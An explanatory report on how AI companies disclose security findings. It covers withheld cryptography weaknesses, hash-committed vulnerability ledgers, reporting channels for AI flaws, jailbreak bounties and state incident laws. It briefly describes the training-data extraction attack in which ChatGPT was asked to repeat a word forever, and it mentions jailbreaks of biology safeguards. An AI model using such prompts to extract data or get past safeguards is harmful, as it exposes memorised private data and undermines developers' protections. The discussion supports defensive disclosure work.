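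AI companies now face the same decision about mathematical discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In the statement, they name no affected algorithm, withhold the methods and exact dates of discovery, and don't promise to publish them later.

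Unlike ordinary flaws, these weaknesses already have a remedy. According to the companies, they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. So an organisation can start moving to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The two companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

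Withholding the algorithm still makes defence harder. A bank with hundreds of systems can't tell which to move first, and outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Attackers have also learned that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them.

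Secrecy seems justified for now, because moving the world's computers to new cryptography takes years and attackers could use a working method at once. But the companies accept that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, so secrecy helps only if organisations use the delay to replace the vulnerable systems.

### How Anthropic's ledger keeps a secret on record

When a company withholds its findings, outsiders usually have to take its word that they exist. Anthropic's public ledger partly solves this with a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Anyone who has the document can calculate the same code, but recovering the document from the code is impractical. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different code.

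For each finding, Anthropic puts the project's name, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and other details into a file with a fixed layout. It first publishes only the file's hash and a date. After telling the maintainer, it also publishes the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the project's name and the type of flaw. Readers can then download the original file and check that its hash matches the one published earlier.

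A match proves that the file hasn't changed since the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that Anthropic found it on the date given. Anthropic notes that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Firm evidence of the date would require a saved copy of the ledger. Readers also can't use the ledger to learn about findings that Anthropic never entered. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, compared with almost 38,000 possible flaws.

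A hash also cannot make a company publish on time. In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger from its launch on 22 May until late August. In November, it acknowledged that some serious findings were still unpublished after the deadline and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

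Garrity also complained that the policy was unclear. Anthropic promised to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but also to wait 45 days after a patch. The new version has the same problem with shorter periods. If a patch comes out on day 20, one passage implies publication that day, while another implies that full technical details will follow on day 50. Anthropic may mean to publish a brief notice first and the full account later, but it doesn't explain this in the policy.

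AI testers could use the same method for red-team transcripts. A company could publish a transcript's hash on the day of the test and later show an auditor that nobody had edited the record since. For a redacted release, it could hash each message separately, adding random text to each so that nobody could guess the short ones from their hashes. Readers could then check the published messages against their hashes while the others stayed secret.

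### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Coordinated disclosure can work for flaws in AI systems too. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print text from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. They warned that blocking this one prompt wouldn't stop the model from memorising its training data.

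There is often no established way to make such a report. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommend three changes:

- Testers would use a standard form that records the system's version, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might affect.
- AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
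- A shared centre would pass reports to every company that might be affected.

The third change matters most for attacks that transfer between models. If a tester tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but if the tester publishes the prompt, attackers see it too. A central collection would be a tempting target for thieves, like the EU's, but its operator could reduce that risk by sending each company only the reports relevant to its models.

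Many AI companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a tester who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach. Safe harbour gives testers legal protection, which makes private reporting safer, but it doesn't settle when they may publish. Some companies that pay for flaws also require secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat all of a set of biology safeguards, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without a publication date, such a programme is much closer to indefinite secrecy than to coordinated disclosure.

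In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) proposed that companies send a central body their red-team results and logs of how they responded. Outsiders could also submit reports voluntarily. The proposal relied on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

State laws now require a narrower kind of report. In California, large AI developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the office will publish anonymised summaries each year. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires the state to publish individual reports. Both cover only serious incidents, so an ordinary jailbreak found in a test would rarely count.

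### The options for AI material

Most research on disclosure rules concerns software flaws. In the table, "measured" means a study tested the effect on the kind of material in that column, and "inferred" means the judgement follows from software security or from how the arrangement works.

| Way of disclosing | Red-team transcripts | Evaluation environments | Detection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Filters can learn from single examples (measured); how often attackers copy them (unknown) | Models memorise or look up answers (measured) | Testers can evade many rules (measured); how often attackers rehearse (unknown) |
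| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Gives the provider of a hosted model time to respond (inferred) | Protects unpatched flaws until the deadline (inferred) | Little gain from waiting unless the rule reveals an unpatched flaw (inferred) |
| Early sharing with vetted firms | A few filter makers could protect many customers (inferred) | Slows the spread of answers (inferred) | Makes rehearsal harder but leaves out small organisations (inferred) |
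| Government first | Effect on attacks (unknown) | Officials can repeat the tests (inferred); effect on attacks (unknown) | Effect on attacks (unknown) |
| Indefinite secrecy | How soon others find the same attack (unknown) | Protects the test but prevents outside checks (inferred) | How much harder evasion becomes (unknown) |
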